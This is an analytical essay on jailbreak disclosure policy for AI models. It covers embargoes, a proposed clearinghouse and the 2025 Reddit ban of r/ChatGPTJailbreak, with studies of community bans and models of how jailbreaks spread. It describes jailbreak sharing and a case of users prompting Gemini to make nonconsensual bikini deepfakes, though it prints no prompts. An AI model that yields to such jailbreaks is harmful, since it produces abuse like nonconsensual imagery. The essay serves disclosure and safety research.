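A publication deadline puts pressure on developers without first giving attackers the prompt. That is the best reply to supporters of immediate release, who say that developers act only under pressure and can cite Barton-Cooper's unanswered email. CERT/CC has usually published flaws after 45 days, even if the vendor has no patch. Many of the flaws that Arora and colleagues studied went through its system, so a short delay might preserve much of the benefit they measured. But a deadline works only if somebody at the company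 receives the report, and a finder who has signed an NDA can't threaten to publish.

Publishing a jailbreak also informs businesses choosing a model, other companies with the same weakness, and officials, who all have an interest in knowing that safeguards fail. Those who favour delay can answer that most of these people don't need the jailbreak's text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, but would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They would exempt reports to governments and other affected companies from these limits.

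General descriptions are less useful to defenders, who need examples to train a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to exchange such information privately. This could give Anthropic, Google and OpenAI what they need without a public release, but a small company that hosts an open model would still have only the published general description.

The main argument for waiting to publish is that a fix takes time and attackers can use a published prompt in the meantime. Supporters of release answer that an embargo can become permanent, because a company that decides for itself how severe a jailbreak is and when the finder may speak has little reason to fix it quickly. In software, vendors who break promises or threaten researchers sometimes lose control of when a flaw is published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six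 Microsoft flaws.

A second argument for waiting is that attackers can learn from a published jailbreak even after it is fixed. If variants still work, attackers can use the published text to find them. Supporters of release can reply that independent researchers could use the same text to show that the fix was too narrow. The developer could reduce the risk of leaving working variants by letting the finder test reworded versions before the embargo ends.

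Neither side has a good solution for models whose weights people have already downloaded. Nobody can repair those copies, so waiting 90 days before publishing only delays the harm. Keeping the jailbreak secret permanently would protect the copies as long as nobody else found it, but it would also keep their users from learning about the weakness.

### One embargo for several developers

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the companies won't finish their fixes on the same day. If each of five developers has an independent 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, the chance that all five do so is only 33%. A finder who waits for every fix lets the slowest company set the publication date, but publishing on day 90 exposes the users of any model that is still vulnerable.

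Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would grade every jailbreak by one standard, pay and credit finders, and publish how long each model took to fix. Researchers could use those records to repeat Arora and colleagues' analysis for jailbreaks if each entry included the dates of the report, the publication and the fix.

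Part of what the clearinghouse would need already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. Developers can still choose not to respond. If one company ignores the deadline, the clearinghouse would have to decide whether to publish the jailbreak anyway, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't give a rule for deciding.

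## What happens when a platform removes a jailbreak community

On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum where people shared ways around the safeguards of AI models. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported the ban the same day. It said the forum had more than 229,000 members and that Reddit had given no warning.

### Why Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak

The forum had grown about eighteenfold since 2023, when Shen and colleagues noted that it had attracted 12,800 members in six months. That already placed it in the top 5% of subreddits.

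After the ban, visitors saw a notice that the forum had broken Reddit's sitewide Rule 8. PiunikaWeb says this rule usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an unsigned opinion piece, also cites Rule 8 and complains that the rule doesn't clearly match anything the members did. Some people guessed that jailbreak prompts might disrupt Reddit's deals to supply data to companies such as OpenAI, but PiunikaWeb offers no evidence for this.

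Sexual images may better explain the ban. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, summarises a WIRED investigation published within a week of the ban. Users of one subreddit had exchanged prompts for making Google's Gemini change women's clothes in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another replied with a deepfake. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED alerted it. A spokesperson said the site's rules prohibit intimate images made without consent and that Reddit had banned the subreddit. Mwende doesn't name the subreddit, but the date and subject fit r/ChatGPTJailbreak. If it was the same forum, a complaint about images, rather than a general objection to jailbreaks, may have led to the ban.

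The person who asked for the picture didn't need a jailbreak, because someone else on the forum did the work. Closing a forum ends that kind of help there, even if every prompt survives elsewhere, but it doesn't remove the weakness in the model. WIRED's limited tests produced similar images with basic prompts in plain English.

### Where the members went

PiunikaWeb reported that former members were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. The article gives no figures and came out within hours of the ban, so it can't show where people settled. Nobody appears to have published a count of jailbreak posts before and after the ban. Reddit prohibits ban evasion, so anyone who opened a replacement subreddit risked losing it too.

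Sharing could probably resume with far fewer people than the membership figure suggests. In 2023, the forum had about 13,500 members, but Shen and colleagues extracted jailbreak prompts from only 183 accounts there, or 1.4%. They may have missed prompts in unusual formats, and other members may have contributed by testing prompts or commenting. Still, most members probably came to read. A few hundred writers could move to a Discord server in a day, though many of the readers would never learn that it existed.

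X was also changing its rules. Terms due to take effect on 15 January 2026 prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and allowed X to close the accounts of people who broke them. Pliny the Liberator, who had drawn attention to the clause, still announced a jailbreak on X in June 2026. X may not have enforced the clause against such posts, or the clause may apply only to attacks on X's own systems. Either way, a simple comparison of jailbreak sharing before and after December 2025 could fail to separate the effects of the two companies' decisions.

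### Copies that outlast their source

When Reddit bans a subreddit, it removes the old posts from view. Many of the prompts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak had already been copied before the ban. Shen and colleagues took their Reddit data from Pushshift and Arctic Shift, two archives of posts kept outside Reddit. Their dataset contains 225 jailbreak prompts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, more than half of those they found on Reddit.

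JailbreakChat became inactive without a ban. Shen and colleagues say it stopped updating after May 2023, but its contents survived in archived pages and research datasets. Piet and colleagues used them to train detectors. One of the popular prompts that Chu and colleagues tested in 2024 still worked almost every time on GPT-3.5.

The archives preserved JailbreakChat's prompts, but the saved rankings no longer update. The site briefly vetted each new prompt, let users change their votes as results changed, and ranked prompts by net votes. Someone who opens a page saved in June 2023 sees what worked for users that month and has to test the prompts to find out which still work.

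Shen and colleagues told FlowGPT's security team about the site's jailbreaks, and the team began an investigation, but the site is not known to have removed them. The two large groups of prompts found only on FlowGPT were still gaining new prompts on 17 and 18 December 2023, close to the end of the study. The warning has no published date, so it may have come after those posts. Deleting the site's 405 jailbreak prompts would have made them harder for ordinary users to find, but the researchers' dataset would still have contained them.

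A widely copied jailbreak is unlikely to disappear completely. In 2023, the larger groups of prompts appeared in seven sources on average. If each of seven sources had an independent 80% chance of closing, the chance that at least one stayed open would be 79%. But a surviving copy is useful only to people who can find it, and only while it still works on the model.

### What earlier bans on Reddit did

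Researchers have measured how Reddit bans affect other kinds of community. In 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, r/CoonTown and several other subreddits for breaking its harassment policy. *You Can't Stay Here*, by Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, examined how closing the first two affected their users and the rest of the site. The study used more than 100 million posts and comments, and measured hate speech with words extracted automatically from the banned forums. According to Vice, more accounts than expected stopped using Reddit, and those that stayed used much less hate speech.

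The study couldn't show what people did after leaving Reddit. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that set up their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame their looks for their lack of relationships, in November 2017. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The researchers collected posts from each subreddit for the 120 days before Reddit acted and from the new website for the 120 days afterwards.

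They fitted this line to each daily measure of activity:

y = α₀ + β₀t + αi + βit

Here t is the number of days since Reddit acted, and i is 0 before that day and 1 after it. The coefficient α is the sudden change in activity, and β is the change in its trend. The researchers left out the 15 days before and after that day because many people registered new usernames during the move and would have looked like newcomers.

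The table uses their coefficients to compare the level on the day Reddit acted (α₀) with the level on the new website (α₀ + α).

| Daily measure | r/The_Donald | Its new site | Change | r/Incels | Its new site | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 215 | 137 | −36% | 225 | 10 | −96% |
| Active users | 7,593 | 2,819 | −63% | 960 | 183 | −81% |
| Posts | 26,650 | 12,234 | −54% | 4,840 | 2,189 | −55% |

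Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead divide each drop by the average for the whole period before the move. By that method, posts fell by 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. The r/Incels figure is larger because that community had been growing quickly, so its average was well below its final level.

The people who moved posted more often than the average member had on Reddit, mainly because the less active members didn't move. Among users who kept the same name on both sites, the typical number of posts fell by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels.

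Some of the missing activity may have continued elsewhere. After the r/Incels ban, for example, an older subreddit called r/Braincels reportedly became popular until Reddit banned it too. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted only the official new sites, so their figures may overstate the total decline.

The smaller community could also be more extreme. On the new r/The_Donald site, a larger share of posts about the group's favourite targets were toxic, though the researchers found no significant increase for r/Incels. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, by Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues, describes the results of other work on community bans as mixed.

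### Which effects could apply to jailbreaks

A jailbreak forum would probably lose newcomers too, since a Discord server is harder to find by chance than a subreddit, and fewer people would then copy each prompt. A jailbreak that each sharer initially passes to two others (an R0 of 2) eventually reaches about 80% of its potential audience. Cutting the rate of sharing by 40% would reduce R0 to 1.2 and the final audience to about 31%. A cut of 55%, similar to the drop in posts in the table, would reduce R0 to 0.9, and a jailbreak that started with one sharer would reach ten people on average.

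This calculation assumes that jailbreak sharing falls in proportion to posting, which nobody has measured. It also leaves out large broadcasts, such as the tweet that spread DAN 5.0, and closing a subreddit would do little to stop those. The ban might considerably slow the spread of a typical prompt but barely affect the most famous ones.

Moderators also organised the two communities' moves, each backing a single public website, and r/The_Donald had promoted its site for months before Reddit restricted the forum. PiunikaWeb, by contrast, describes r/ChatGPTJailbreak's members as scattering across several places. Scattered groups may share less with one another, which would slow copying further. They could also continue in private, and a researcher would then mistake the missing data for a decline.

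The number of posts matters less for jailbreaks than for hate speech. Halving the number of hateful posts reduces the abuse people read, but anyone determined to find a jailbreak may still find a copy after half of them are removed. Casual users will probably give up first, and they are also less likely to attempt something dangerous. A ban could therefore prevent a large share of uses but a much smaller share of the serious harm.

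A ban can affect a jailbreak's half-life only indirectly, by changing what people do, because the model still responds to the prompt in the same way. With fewer users to test and reword prompts, a technique might die out sooner after a patch. But if the developer takes longer to notice it, the technique will keep working for longer.

### What developers lose when a forum closes

RoboRhythms argues that closing the forum hid weaknesses instead of fixing them, since its members had acted as unpaid testers in public. This is plausible because Anthropic pays firms to watch public forums for jailbreaks. Researchers also lose a source of examples. But the article gives no evidence that jailbreaking moved out of sight, and developers can follow users to some of the new places, as Shen and colleagues did when they found six Discord servers through a public directory.

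Whether this cost outweighs the benefit depends on two proportions. If people use a jailbreak u times a day, the expected number of uses before detection is about u/(ku + m), where k is the chance that one use exposes it and m is the developer's daily chance of finding it on a forum. If a ban leaves a fraction a of the use and a fraction b of the developer's chance of finding the post, the new total is

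au / (kau + bm)

This is smaller than the old total only when a is less than b, which means the ban cuts use by a larger proportion than it cuts the developer's chance of finding the jailbreak on a forum.

The table gives invented examples in which k is 1 in 10,000.

| Situation | Uses per day | Daily chance of finding the post | Average time to detection | Uses before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
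| Forum open | 100 | 10% | 9 days | 910 |
| Forum closed, developer follows most users | 45 | 8% | 12 days | 530 |
| Forum closed, developer loses track of most users | 45 | 2% | 41 days | 1,840 |

In the last case, daily use falls by more than half, but total use before detection doubles. A developer that rarely learned anything from the forum would lose little when it closed, because m would already be close to zero.

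### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether bans lengthen spread lag, researchers would need the date of each jailbreak's first copy on the same set of platforms before and after a ban. A comparison group of jailbreaks that never circulated on the banned forum would help separate the ban's effect from the effects of other changes, such as a new model or X's new terms.

One ban would probably provide too few cases. If lags roughly follow an exponential distribution, a study would need about 33 independent jailbreaks before the ban and 33 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the average lag, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 25% increase would take about 315 before and 315 after. Shen and colleagues found only 11 large groups of prompts in a year. Researchers could combine several bans, but they would need far more closures of jailbreak forums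 than anyone has documented. Hate-speech researchers have had more closures to study. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) examines June 2020, when Reddit closed thousands of forums at once without banning their users.

Private sharing could make the result misleading. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak on a private server, and it reaches a public forum after 60 days and a website after 70. The lag to the website is 70 days, but a researcher who can't see the server would record 10. A ban that drove the first posts into private groups could therefore make jailbreaks appear to spread faster even if they spread more slowly. Researchers would need group members to supply dates or server administrators to share their records.

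Trujillo and colleagues identify words that are unusually common in a community and track its users on Reddit before and after a ban. Their method could show how many former members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak continued to discuss jailbreaks publicly elsewhere on Reddit, but it would need archives that include the forum's posts up to December 2025.

To measure half-life, researchers would instead have to test the deployed models every week with jailbreaks from before and after the ban, using the same requests and the same threshold for failure. They would also need to know when and how the developer learned of each jailbreak. OpenAI could publish the share of ChatGPT jailbreaks that it first found on public forums, before and after December 2025, without revealing any prompts. If that share fell and the average patch lag rose, that would be evidence that closing the forum had made jailbreaks last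 longer.
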